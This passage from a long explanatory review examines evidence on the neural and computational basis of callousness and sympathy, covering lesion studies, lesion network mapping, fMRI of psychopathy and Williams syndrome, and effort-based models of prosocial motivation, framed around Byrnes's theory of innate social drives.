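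The findings on amygdala damage are mostly about fear, and a fearless person can still be kind. SM reportedly shows a normal range of emotion when she is with other people. The South African patients are as generous to their friends as healthy people are, whereas callousness in psychopathy usually extends to friends and family. Amygdala damage therefore seems to reproduce the weak reaction to threats seen in psychopathy, but not the general lack of concern for others. This single dissociation suggests that weak fear is not enough to make someone callous, but it doesn't show that the amygdala is normal in psychopathy. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, notes that the amygdala tends to be smaller in people with psychopathic traits but calls the relationship complex.

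An overactive or misdirected amygdala might also have effects that losing the amygdala doesn't. If a faulty thermostat keeps a house cold, removing it won't necessarily make the house cold in the same way.

### Working for a stranger

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes, seems closer to a loss of concern for others. Earlier studies reported that people with such damage were less generous, felt less guilt and made unusual moral judgements, such as accepting harm for the greater good more readily. But most of those studies had fewer than ten patients, and in many of the games they used, giving less to someone else meant keeping more, so low giving could reflect either weak concern for others or strong interest in money.

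Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, avoided both problems. They tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Almost all the injuries came from bleeding around the brain, at least two years earlier. The team grouped the patients by where the damage was, so it did not select its main group for having become selfish.

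Each person first squeezed a handle as hard as possible. In each of 150 trials they could then rest for one credit or squeeze at 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum for between two and ten credits. Half the trials earned money for themselves and half for a stranger. They had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door, and believed that the stranger would never find out about the task. (The stranger was in fact working with the experimenters.)

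This works like the imagined test with iced water and electric shocks, but the trials in which people worked for themselves also show how much each person minds the effort.

| Ventromedial patients compared with | Credits earned for the stranger | Credits earned for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 27% fewer | 5% fewer (could be chance) |
| Patients with other damage | 24% fewer | No difference |

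The patients' odds of accepting an offer to work for the stranger were about a third of a healthy person's. If healthy people accepted 80 per cent of the offers, the patients would accept about 57 per cent. When the patients did agree to work, they squeezed hard enough in 87 per cent of the stranger's trials, compared with 95 per cent of their own. Healthy people managed about 97 per cent for both.

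A general lack of motivation can't explain this, because the patients worked as hard as other people when the reward was for themselves. That makes the result better evidence for a specifically social loss than any finding about SM. But the loss could be either a missing sympathy drive or a low gain on all social rewards. The experiment deliberately excluded the stranger's approval as a reward, so nobody knows whether these patients would also have worked less to be liked.

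The loss was not purely social either, because the difficulty of the work affected the patients' choices less than healthy people's, whoever received the money. Healthy people accepted 92 per cent of the easiest offers and 64 per cent of the hardest, while the patients accepted 81 and 63 per cent.

The location of the damage within the area also mattered. When Lockwood and colleagues compared the patients' damage point by point, damage on the inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other, was associated with working less for the stranger and more for oneself. Damage further to the side was associated with the reverse, relative to other ventromedial patients. The group's average hid these two opposite tendencies, as Caramazza might have expected. The study had only 25 patients, and their injuries were irregular, so the team does not claim a sharp boundary between the two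 parts. The experimenters also knew which group each person belonged to and had not registered their analysis in advance.

Byrnes would say that the inner surface doesn't hold a sympathy drive, because it is cortex and so part of the Learning Subsystem. On his theory, these patients have lost some of what they had learned about the value of helping people, or the ability to act on it. They had decades of ordinary social life before the damage, unlike people who suffer such damage in infancy.

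### One network for every symptom?

People who turn to crime after a brain injury often have damage in different places. Michael Fox and other researchers developed lesion network mapping to look for something these places have in common. They mark each patient's damage on a standard brain, then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions' activity normally rises and falls with activity at that spot. They then combine the results from all the patients. Two injuries in different places may affect the same network.

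*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied lesion network mapping to 17 people whose criminal behaviour began after a brain injury. In healthy brains, the areas damaged in these people are all connected to one network, which includes regions for moral judgement, weighing up options and understanding other minds. The result was similar in a further 23 cases where it was less certain that the criminal behaviour began after the injury. The network did not include regions involved in empathy. If that is right, these people may have become criminals without losing whatever makes another person's pain unpleasant.

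Only a small fraction of people with damage in any of these places commit a crime. Fox said in Harvard University's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the network could predict crime. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to write up a patient with a brain injury and a criminal record, and not the many patients with the same injury and no record. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026), 25 of 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour fell into one group, whose network centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and closely resembled the earlier network.

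Such resemblances may mean less than they seem to. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the basic procedure reduces to simple arithmetic:

score of a region = average of its normal connections to each patient's damaged area

The connection data come from the same healthy people, whatever condition the patients have. Scattered injuries therefore tend to produce a map of the brain's best-connected regions, just as a search for the one airport with flights to twenty randomly chosen provincial airports would usually lead to the country's main hub and reveal little about those twenty. The team re-analysed 102 published maps and found that each strongly resembled 24 of the others on average, although the conditions ranged from migraine to addiction. When they moved the injuries from one study to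 random places, the new maps usually correlated with the original at around 0.8.

Fox and his colleague Shan Siddiqi replied that they already guard against this by comparing each map with maps for other conditions, and that their results survive it. Darby's team had made such a comparison with four other syndromes. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can repair a method that always draws on the same set of connections. František Váša, a researcher at King's College London, told Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, that the truth probably lies between the two positions.

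A stricter test supports him. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, moved each set of injuries to random places 10,000 times and kept only the regions that scored higher with the real injuries than with the random ones. A plausible network remained for visual problems, for memory loss and for stuttering, but none remained for migraine or for a random mixture of injuries. The preprint's ten conditions don't include criminal behaviour, so the claim that acquired criminality spares empathy still needs this test.

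Even a map that passes loses some of the causal evidence that makes lesions valuable, because its connections are only correlations between regions in other people's brains. Hirabayashi (2026) points out in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that a map therefore cannot show which part of a network produces a symptom, or whether a treatment should excite or inhibit that part.

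### Damage to the drives themselves

If Byrnes is right, none of these patients has clearly lost an innate drive. The most direct test would be to study a patient who had lost only the compassion / spite circuit, somewhere in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

Neurologists are unlikely to meet a patient with damage to only one circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The hypothalamus contains circuits for hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and hormones in a very small space, and the brainstem keeps people breathing. The average injury in Lockwood and colleagues' experiment measured about three cubic centimetres, which is large enough to cover most or all of the hypothalamus. A tumour or stroke in either region usually affects several functions at once and can be fatal if severe.

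A survivor who became indifferent to other people would also be hard to interpret. Damage to these regions often makes people drowsy or less alert, and on Byrnes's theory low arousal alone could explain the indifference. To show that a patient had specifically lost sympathy, a doctor would need to find that she was as alert as before, still enjoyed her meals and still cared what her friends thought of her.

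## What does brain imaging add?

Brain imaging lets researchers study people without waiting for an accident that damages the hypothalamus and little else. They have scanned hundreds of prisoners and many people with Williams syndrome, and most claims about "the psychopathic brain" come from imaging. It adds less than the number of studies might suggest, because the findings often disagree and because it is hard to tell what an active region is doing.

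### What a scanner measures

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a still image of the brain, from which software estimates the volume of each region or the thickness and surface area of the cortex. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood arrives over the next few seconds, and the scanner can detect it because its magnetic properties differ slightly from those of oxygen-poor blood. The signal is therefore a slow, indirect measure of neural activity, averaged over a cube of tissue typically two or three millimetres across.

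The signal means little by itself, so researchers compare two conditions, such as looking at fearful faces and neutral ones. Suppose, in invented units, that a healthy woman's amygdala responds at 8 to fearful faces and 5 to neutral ones, a difference of 3. A patient's amygdala responds at 8 to both, a difference of 0. A paper could report that the patient has a reduced amygdala response to fear, although her response to fearful faces is normal and her response to neutral ones is unusually high.

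### From an active region to a state of mind

Even a reliable difference in activity needs interpreting. A researcher might see activity in the amygdala and conclude that the person is afraid, because other experiments have linked the amygdala to fear. This kind of reasoning is called reverse inference. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack treated it as a matter of odds, much as Davies did with double dissociations. The strength of the inference depends on how much more likely the activity is when the mental process is occurring than when it isn't.

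Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe whose role in language is one of the best-known links between a brain region and a function. In a database of published experiments, it was active in about 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that didn't. The ratio is about 2.3, so seeing activity there would raise the probability that a task involved language only modestly, from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

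The link between the amygdala and fear is weaker. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes an analysis of 91 scanning studies of emotion, 42 of which included fear. The amygdala was the most active region when people looked at signs of fear, but it was not significantly more active than for other emotions. When people felt emotions themselves, the amygdala didn't respond more to fear than to other emotions. The review adds that some of the "fear" pictures in these studies showed things like car accidents, which are unpleasant without being obviously frightening, so the analysis may have missed a real difference. For now, low amygdala activity is poor evidence that a psychopath isn't afraid, and even poorer evidence about whether he cares that someone else is afraid.

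### How reliable is the psychopathic amygdala?

A difference in the amygdala has to show up consistently before anyone interprets it. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) collected 38 studies that compared brain structure with scores on the Psychopathy Checklist, and 45 reviews and other summaries of such studies. They counted how many of the results in each were null, meaning the researchers found no significant difference.

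| Null results | In the original studies | In the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All brain regions | 507 of 791 (64%) | 90 of 1,001 (9%) |
| Amygdala | 6 of 13 (46%) | 3 of 116 (3%) |

The reviews contain more amygdala results than the original studies because many reviews cite the same papers. Someone who read only the reviews would think that almost every study of the amygdala had found something wrong with it. The seven positive results also differ from one another. Four were a smaller amygdala, one was a larger amygdala, one was a difference in the shape of its surface, and one was a nonlinear relationship with psychopathy scores. Fifteen of the reviews recommended practical uses, such as judging criminal responsibility or choosing treatments, and all 15 concluded that psychopathy has a basis in the brain.

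Functional imaging studies have not settled whether psychopaths have an underactive amygdala. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 of these studies and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity during tasks in an area that included the amygdala, which fits poorly with that theory. Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs (2022) then systematically reviewed the reliability of the amygdala findings. A later review, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), cites their review and Jalava's as evidence that the link between psychopathy and the amygdala is less consistent than researchers had thought.

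The 2024 review covered the middle of the frontal lobes, including the ventromedial area whose loss made Lockwood's patients less willing to work for a stranger. It included 101 studies of adults. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4 per cent were null, which leaves about 230 positive results. If psychopathy had nothing to do with these regions, the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce about 79 positives by chance. The excess could be due to researchers reporting positive results more readily than null ones. The positive results were also scattered widely across the area.

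A null result doesn't prove that there is no difference. If a real difference is small and each study has only a one in five chance of detecting it, 80 per cent of the tests will be null. But studies with more statistical power should then detect it much more often, and Deming and colleagues report that such studies had only a marginally lower rate of null results. Ventromedial damage can evidently weaken concern for a stranger, but that doesn't show that psychopaths lack concern because of a fault in the same region.

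In a much larger study, *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) scanned 804 prisoners and divided the cortex into 360 regions. Men who scored higher on the personality factor of the checklist had more surface area in 103 of these regions and less in none. Few people had looked for this pattern, and earlier studies had mostly reported that psychopaths have less grey matter. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, for example, found that the whole brain was 1.45 per cent smaller in psychopathic people, although no single region was associated with their total scores after correction for the number of tests.

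Radecki's team also gave the men a questionnaire about empathy. As expected, those with higher scores on the personality factor reported less concern for people in trouble. But reported concern was not related to the thickness or area of any part of the cortex. The study therefore found a brain correlate of psychopathy, but not of concern for others, which is the trait an engineer would want to copy. The prisoners may not have described their own kindness honestly, which could hide a real relationship, and the study did not cover the amygdala or the hypothalamus.

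An essay in Nautilus by one of Jalava's co-authors goes further and denies that there is reliable evidence of any brain abnormality in psychopathy. If another team replicates the finding about surface area, that claim will be too strong, but a larger cortex still wouldn't show that a drive is missing.

### Empathy on request

The best-known functional study of psychopathy is more useful than a simple comparison of groups because it gave the same participants different instructions. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Meffert explains in TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* that the participants first watched the films as they would watch a favourite movie. They then watched again with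 an instruction to "feel with" one of the hands, according to Live Science's *Coldhearted Psychopaths Feel Empathy Too*. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in the same ways to identify the regions each person used for his own actions and sensations.

On the first viewing, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the other participants, but on the second the difference shrank markedly. An instruction would not have helped if the offenders' brains had been unable to represent another person's touch or pain, so they seemed to have the capacity but not to use it unprompted. Drayton's dot task gave a similar result for representing what other people can see, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists several more tasks on which people with psychopathic traits do worse only when nobody has told them to take another person's perspective.

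This counts against the idea that the missing part is the ability to model other people's feelings. An agent with that ability might still be callous if nothing led it to use it. But the experiment can't show why the offenders didn't empathise until they were told to. They may have paid little attention to the films, learned to ignore such things, or found no reward in empathising, as Byrnes suspects of the men in Drayton's study. The instruction would have given them a reason to empathise in any of these cases.

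The result is also little evidence of whether they minded. A man can imagine a slap on the hand vividly enough to activate the regions that handle touch, yet not be troubled that someone else received it. In Byrnes's circuit, the apparent feeling could be present while the arousal that turns it into displeasure stayed low. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the idea that psychopaths can empathise but don't do so spontaneously "somewhat speculative", because the evidence for it in this experiment was entirely neural. The University of Groningen (2013), where Meffert did the work, left open whether psychopathic people can switch their empathy on and off in real life.

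Another experiment from the same year produced a conflicting result. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed prisoners pictures of accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. According to Medical News Today, the researchers asked the 121 men to imagine the accident happening either to themselves or to somebody else. Men with high psychopathy scores had a typical brain response when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's, so the explicit instruction did not restore the response. The two experiments used different pictures, wording and groups of offenders, so each result may hold for its own task. Meffert's finding therefore gives reason to doubt that psychopaths are incapable of empathy, but it does not firmly show that they are capable of it.

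Psychopaths respond typically when they imagine themselves in pain, which is also mild evidence against Millidge's suggestion that they feel little for others because they feel little for themselves.

Decety's team also saw more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when the men with high scores imagined other people in pain, and suggested that the men might enjoy it. Such enjoyment would be relevant to Byrnes's circuit, which produces spite as well as sympathy. But inferring enjoyment from activity in a brain region is a reverse inference, and this activity doesn't establish it, because the ventral striatum also responds to surprising and unpleasant events.

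Meffert's pattern may not be specific to psychopathy. Other researchers pointed out in a letter to the journal that autistic people can also show fairly normal responses to other people's experiences when an experimenter tells them to empathise, and abnormal ones otherwise. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, welcomed the comparison. Autistic people are not generally callous, so people with the same pattern of brain responses can treat others very differently.

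### Faces and scenes in Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome combines friendliness to strangers with anxiety about other things, which is partly why imaging research on it has compared responses to social and non-social threats. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned people with the syndrome while they looked at threatening faces and at threatening scenes with no people in them. Participants with the syndrome had weaker amygdala responses to the faces than healthy volunteers did, and stronger responses to the scenes.

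The stronger response to the scenes makes this result valuable because it rules out the possibility that the weak response to faces came from a generally sluggish amygdala or drowsy participants. The pattern also matches what clinicians see, and it suggests that the friendliness comes from reduced wariness of people rather than general fearlessness. However, the results may not apply to most people with the syndrome. *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?* gives the average IQ in the syndrome as 50 to 60, whereas Meyer-Lindenberg selected people of normal intelligence, which made the comparison with healthy volunteers fairer.

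In 2009, Brian Haas and colleagues also found a weak amygdala response to fearful faces. But they found an unusually strong response to happy faces, which fits an attraction to people at least as well as a lack of wariness. Their task used only faces, so it did not test the result for scenes.

A weak amygdala response might suggest that people with Williams syndrome fail to notice fearful faces. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* counts against this, because it found that they had the usual advantage in spotting a fearful face among neutral ones. The same paper describes a rival explanation that centers on the frontal lobes rather than the amygdala. Most people may feel some urge to approach others but hold it back, and people with Williams syndrome may have trouble doing so because their frontal lobes work differently. If so, their social drives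 could be ordinary.

The most clearly replicated result concerns how people see faces. In *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents*, young people with Williams syndrome did two tasks with faces and two that required judging positions in space. The fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces, was overactive only in the two face tasks. A region involved in spatial judgements was underactive only in the two spatial tasks. Because each difference appeared in both tasks of its kind, it is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one task. Earlier studies had reported similar differences in adults.

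Activity in the fusiform gyrus doesn't show why people with Williams syndrome process faces so much. *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* notes that they look at faces for longer than other people, which could raise that activity. They might look longer because they enjoy it, because faces grab their attention, or because strangers' faces don't make them wary. Finding the difference in activity in children doesn't rule out an effect of looking longer, since a ten-year-old has already had ten years of practice looking at faces.

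### A warning from autism

The social motivation theory of autism, which Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out in 2012, shows what can go wrong when researchers try to explain a condition by a weak social drive. According to the theory, autistic children find other people less rewarding from early in life, so they pay less attention to people and get less practice at understanding them. Low motivation would then cause their difficulties with social understanding, rather than the other way around.

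Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar objected in 2019 that the theory wrongly treats seeming uninterested in others as a lack of interest. Many autistic people say they want friends and company. Some may look uninterested because they avoid eye contact, but they avoid it because it is overwhelming or because they listen better without it. The objection fits Byrnes's guess that eye contact triggers too much arousal in many autistic people, although his theory also predicts a weaker wish for admiration.

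Imaging seemed to avoid the problem by measuring the brain's response to reward directly. In 2018, Caitlin Clements and colleagues combined 13 fMRI studies and found that autistic people responded atypically both to social rewards, such as smiling faces, and to non-social rewards, such as money. Their responses to their own special interests tended to be stronger than those of other people. These findings don't look like the result of one weak social drive among otherwise normal drives.

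An invented example shows why it matters to measure responses to money as well as smiles. Suppose a reward region in most people responds at 10 to a smile and 10 to winning a pound. Alice's responds at 5 to both, while Brian's responds at 5 to the smile and 10 to the pound. A study that used only smiles would give them the same score, and both might appear to have a weak social drive. But Alice responds weakly to reward in general, so only Brian is a candidate for a specifically social difference. For the same reason, Lockwood's patients worked for themselves as well as for a stranger, and Martin's mice could press for milk as well as for company.

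Researchers need to test directly whether the difference between groups is larger for smiles than for money. Without this test, a study might find a group difference of 3 units for smiles, just large enough to be significant, and one of 2.5 units for money, just too small to be. The researchers could then report that the patients responded abnormally to social rewards but normally to money, although the two differences are only 0.5 units apart.

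Even Brian may not have a weak social drive. He may look away from the screen when a face appears, in which case the problem is in the input. Or he may enjoy his friends' smiles but find a photograph of a stranger unrewarding. A good study would therefore track where people look and ask them, outside the scanner, how hard they would work for each reward.

### Can a scanner see the drives?

All of these studies concern the cortex, the amygdala or the striatum, whereas Byrnes's innate drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

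*Hypothalamic subunit volumes and relations to violence and psychopathy in male offenders* (Bell, Rokicki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the uses and limits of structural MRI. Software divided each man's hypothalamus into five parts, which together contain 11 of its nuclei, or clusters of cells. The front upper part was smaller than in healthy men both in the 38 violent offenders with a psychotic disorder and in the 20 without one. Cells in that part help control stress hormones and oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, so a connection with social behaviour is plausible. But early stress can also alter the stress-hormone system, so the difference may result from a violent childhood. The use of two scanners may also have affected the measurements, because all 20 offenders without psychosis were scanned on the same one, compared with 60 per cent of the healthy men.

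Each of the five parts is large compared with the group of neurons behind a single drive. The arcuate nucleus, which shares one part with several other nuclei, contains both AgRP neurons, which increase appetite, and neurons that reduce it. A scan that found this part to be 5 per cent smaller than average therefore could not show whether the person should be more or less hungry than average.

Functional MRI has the same problem, but worse. The signal from a cube of tissue two millimetres across combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons or more, and doesn't show which are active. Suppose the two groups of neurons that Byrnes proposes, one for friends and one for enemies, are mixed in one cube. Thinking of a friend produces 30 units of activity in the first group and 10 in the second, and thinking of an enemy does the reverse. The total is 40 in both cases, so the scan would look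 the same whether the person felt compassion or spite.

Stronger magnets allow smaller cubes, about a millimetre across, which could help if the two groups lie side by side. But each cube would still contain thousands of cells, and near the base of the brain, pulsing arteries and air-filled sinuses blur and distort the image. Telling intermingled groups apart requires identifying the cells themselves. Researchers can do this in living animals or in donated human tissue, but donated tissue can't be studied while the person is feeling something.

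## What does computational modelling add?

Researchers can model behaviour without observing neurons. They record a person's choices, write a formula that could have produced them, and search for the numbers that make the formula fit the choices best. "He lacks concern for others" then becomes the claim that one of these numbers, or parameters, is unusual, and a later experiment can contradict that claim.

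### From a trait to a number

Several parameters could make a man look callous. He may put a low weight on what happens to other people. He may have a low learning rate, so that he is slow to discover which of his actions help or hurt them. He may be insensitive to punishment, so that their anger does little to change his behaviour. He may also find effort more unpleasant than most people do. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026) describes the opposite of the first and last traits, with people helping either because they are very sensitive to others' welfare or because they are less sensitive to the burden on themselves.

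A simple formula for an act that takes effort and benefits someone else is

value of helping = w × benefit to the other person − c × effort²

where w is the weight on the other person's outcome and c is the cost of effort. Squaring the effort makes each further step cost more than the last. Suppose a man can earn a stranger 5 credits with 3 units of effort, or rest and earn the stranger 1 credit. If w is 0.4 and c is 0.2, working is worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and resting is worth 0.4, so he should rest. If the credits were for himself, w would be 1. Working would then be worth 3.2 and resting 1, so he should work.

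Real people are less consistent than this, so the models turn the difference in value into a probability:

chance of working = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference))

A person with a high β nearly always takes the better option. With β at 1, the man works on 90 per cent of such offers for himself and 45 per cent of those for the stranger.

*Prosocial apathy when helping others is too much effort* (2017) introduced the squeezing task that Lockwood's ventromedial patients later did. It found that healthy people are less willing to start hard work for others than for themselves, and use less force even after agreeing to help. The model that usually fits this task best combines w and c in one parameter, K:

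value of working = credits − K × effort²

Each person gets one K for their own credits and another for the stranger's. In the example these are 0.2 and 0.5, and dividing 0.2 by 0.5 gives back the weight of 0.4.

### Working for John

In *Reduced prosocial motivation and effort in adolescents with conduct problems*, Gaule, Martin and colleagues (2024) gave a shorter version of the task to 94 boys aged 11 to 16. Sixty-one had conduct problems, meaning persistent antisocial behaviour, and the researchers used teachers' ratings to divide them into 27 with high callous-unemotional traits and 34 with lower ones. Each boy had 72 trials, with two to six credits on offer for squeezing. In half the trials he could earn vouchers for himself, and in the other half for "John", a boy at another school whom the researchers had made up.

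| Group | Chose to work for himself | Chose to work for John |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct problems, high callous traits | 81% | 41% |
| Conduct problems, lower callous traits | 80% | 44% |
| Typical boys | 80% | 52% |

The groups worked equally often for themselves, so a general dislike of effort can't explain the difference. The ratio of K for John to K for oneself was about 2.0 times as large in the callous boys as in typical boys (margin of error 1.1 to 3.6), and 1.7 times as large in the other boys with conduct problems (1.0 to 3.0). If effort is equally tiring whoever benefits, boys with conduct problems gave John's credits a bit over half the weight that typical boys did.

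But K did not reliably distinguish the callous boys from the other boys with conduct problems, whereas force did. Once they had agreed to work for John, the callous boys squeezed less hard, relative to how they squeezed for themselves, than either of the other groups. They weren't disproportionately likely to miss the target on John's trials, so Gaule and colleagues think they were doing the bare minimum while other boys did more than they had to. The model of choices has no term for this extra force. Its purpose is also unclear, since squeezing beyond the target earned John nothing. Typical boys may have cared more about John, or may just have been keener to look as if they were trying.

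Evidence from adults also suggests a low weight on other people's welfare. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (2025) studied members of the general public who scored above the 95th percentile for psychopathy. The value they placed on other people's welfare fell more steeply with social distance than it did for similar adults with lower scores. They were not in prison, so the effects of imprisonment can't explain the result.

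Still, a person probably doesn't give the same weight to everything that can happen to a stranger. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025), people put in about as much effort to spare a stranger electric shocks as to spare themselves, although people have repeatedly been more selfish in experiments with money. According to the paper, participants may have cared more about gaining money than about avoiding pain. Either way, the weight a boy gives John's vouchers may reveal little about how he would react to John crying.

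The weight also doesn't identify a motive. A boy might work for John out of sympathy, a sense of fairness, or a wish for the experimenter's approval. Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, developed experiments and models to tell such motives apart, since the same person may act on different motives in different settings. An engineer who copied w without knowing the motive might implement Sympathy Reward when the boys were working for something closer to Approval Reward.

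### Two men who make the same choices

Even if sympathy were the only motive, w could be low for two reasons. Suppose that

w = a × k

where a is the person's arousal and k is the strength of his sympathy drive. One man has a = 1 and k = 0.1, so his drive is weak. Another has a = 0.1 and k = 1, so his drive is ordinary but his gain is low. Both have a weight of 0.1. If a stranger's relief amounts to 10 units, it is worth 1 unit to either man. Both will help if helping costs them 0.5, and neither will if it costs 2.

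Collecting more of the men's choices wouldn't help us recover a and k separately, because the formula for value contains only the product of the two. It would be like trying to work out the sides of a rectangle from its area.

A researcher therefore has to measure arousal separately or change it. She might play a burst of noise just before each choice. What she would learn depends on how the noise acts:

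| Value of the stranger's relief | Before | Arousal raised by 0.4 | Arousal doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak drive (a = 1, k = 0.1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Low gain (a = 0.1, k = 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If the noise adds a fixed amount of arousal, the man with low gain becomes much more helpful and the man with a weak drive hardly changes. If it multiplies existing arousal, she still can't tell the two men apart. She would need to find out which it does, for example by recording the men's pupils. She would also need to produce the brief jumps in arousal in Byrnes's theory, which strong coffee or a run round the block might not do.

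Measuring arousal while the men watch the stranger may not separate generally low arousal from a weak drive. Their pupils may widen because they mind what they see, so a weak drive could also produce a small response. A task without other people avoids this problem. If a man's pupils barely react to a sudden noise or a large win at cards, a lack of sympathy can't explain his low arousal. If they react normally to those but not to the stranger, generally low arousal is a poor explanation of his indifference, although he may not notice the stranger or may have learned to ignore such things.

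If low arousal dulls all rewards, as in the broader version of Byrnes's account, the man should also work less for himself in the non-social task. Gaule's callous boys worked for themselves as often as other participants did, which fits a weak drive or a low gain on social rewards alone better than a dulling of all rewards.

Other findings suggest a broader difference. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) linked effort for others to emotional sensitivity in several areas of life. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) measured how strongly people with dementia avoided harming themselves and others. For each extra point on callous traits, aversion to harming others fell by 0.042 and aversion to harming oneself by 0.033. A missing sympathy drive would predict only the fall in aversion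 to harming others. The slopes for total psychopathy scores were also similar (0.0083 for harm to others and 0.0063 for harm to oneself), although the first was statistically significant and the second just missed significance. However, dementia can damage several systems at once, so the same pattern may not hold in people who have been callous since childhood.

If social rewards share a gain, people who respond weakly to one should also respond weakly to the others. Aldridge-Waddon (2021), in *The Influence of Dimensional Psychopathology on Social Reward Processing*, treated admiration, company, letting others take charge and cruelty as separate rewards, and tested money and social rewards in the same people. Adding a measure of arousal to such a design would come close to the experiment needed to test Byrnes's theory.

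### Learning from losses

Insensitivity to punishment raises a similar problem, but here behaviour can sometimes solve it. Models of learning often use a rule like the one in *The Role of Pavlovian Bias in Smoking Cessation Success* (2025):

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (sensitivity × outcome − old expectation)

Suppose two players each start with an expectation of 0 and lose a point, so the outcome is −1. A player with a learning rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1 now expects −0.1, and so does a player with a learning rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2, so their expectations after one loss can't distinguish them. After ten losses, the first player expects −0.65 and the second −0.20, because the first is more sensitive to losing, despite learning more slowly.

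*Conduct disorder is associated with heightened action initiation* (Pauli, Brazil and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, tested 1,418 young people from 11 European countries, 676 of whom had conduct disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis for severe conduct problems. Those with the disorder had a lower learning rate for punishment but an ordinary one for reward. They were also readier to act, regardless of previous outcomes. Without a model, that readiness is easy to mistake for a difference in learning, because someone who responds at every opportunity will receive many rewards and punishments.

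The same distinction matters for the psychopaths in Blair's game, who kept pressing for losing numbers. If they had simply been more inclined to press, they would have missed fewer winning numbers than other players. They didn't, so poor learning from punishment seems the better explanation there. Neither result shows that callousness in particular goes with poor learning from punishment. Pauli and colleagues compared young people with and without conduct disorder, and many children with the diagnosis are not especially callous.

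Fitting a model can also reveal a difference that doesn't show up in scores. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, had two groups of students (43 and 55 people) play a learning game with rewards and punishments. Players with high psychopathic traits did as well as the others, but their fitted learning rate was lower when an outcome in the loss part of the game was better than expected. This differs from Pauli's finding because it concerns learning from escaping a loss. Both samples were small.

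### Learning to help

People also have to learn which of their actions help others. Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021), in *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, asked 75 adults aged 18 to 36 and 77 aged 60 to 80 to learn which symbols most often earned points. The points became money for the participants in some rounds and for a stranger in others. In the rest, nobody got anything, which showed how well people learned when no one's welfare was at stake. Young adults learned faster for themselves than for the stranger, while older adults learned about equally fast for both.

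Among the older adults, those with more callous traits learned more slowly for the stranger (a correlation of −0.33). Among the young adults, the correlation was positive (+0.21), though this could be chance. If callousness consisted partly of slow learning about other people's rewards, the negative correlation should appear in both age groups.

Slow learning may result from weak concern for others. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) reports that people updated their expectations more slowly when choosing for someone else. They also made less use of a mental model of how the task worked, perhaps because they were less willing to make the effort. Both differences tended to be smaller in more prosocial people. An engineer who responded to a low learning rate by improving the agent's learning algorithm could therefore leave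 the weak concern that caused it unchanged.

There is also some doubt about whether learning to reward others matters much to kindness. *Dissociating social reward learning and behavior in alcohol use disorder* (2025) used a similar task with one sample in a laboratory and another online. How quickly people learned to reward others did not predict their generosity in either sample, whether generosity was measured by another task or by a questionnaire.

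### Choosing a model and checking it

Every parameter in these studies comes from a model that somebody chose. Researchers usually fit several and compare them with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion:

score = number of parameters × ln(number of choices) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the choices)

A lower score is better. The first term penalises complexity, because a model with enough parameters can fit anything. With 72 choices, as in Gaule's study, each extra parameter adds about 4.3 points, so it lowers the score only if the better fit subtracts more than that. Gaule's team compared 12 models this way.

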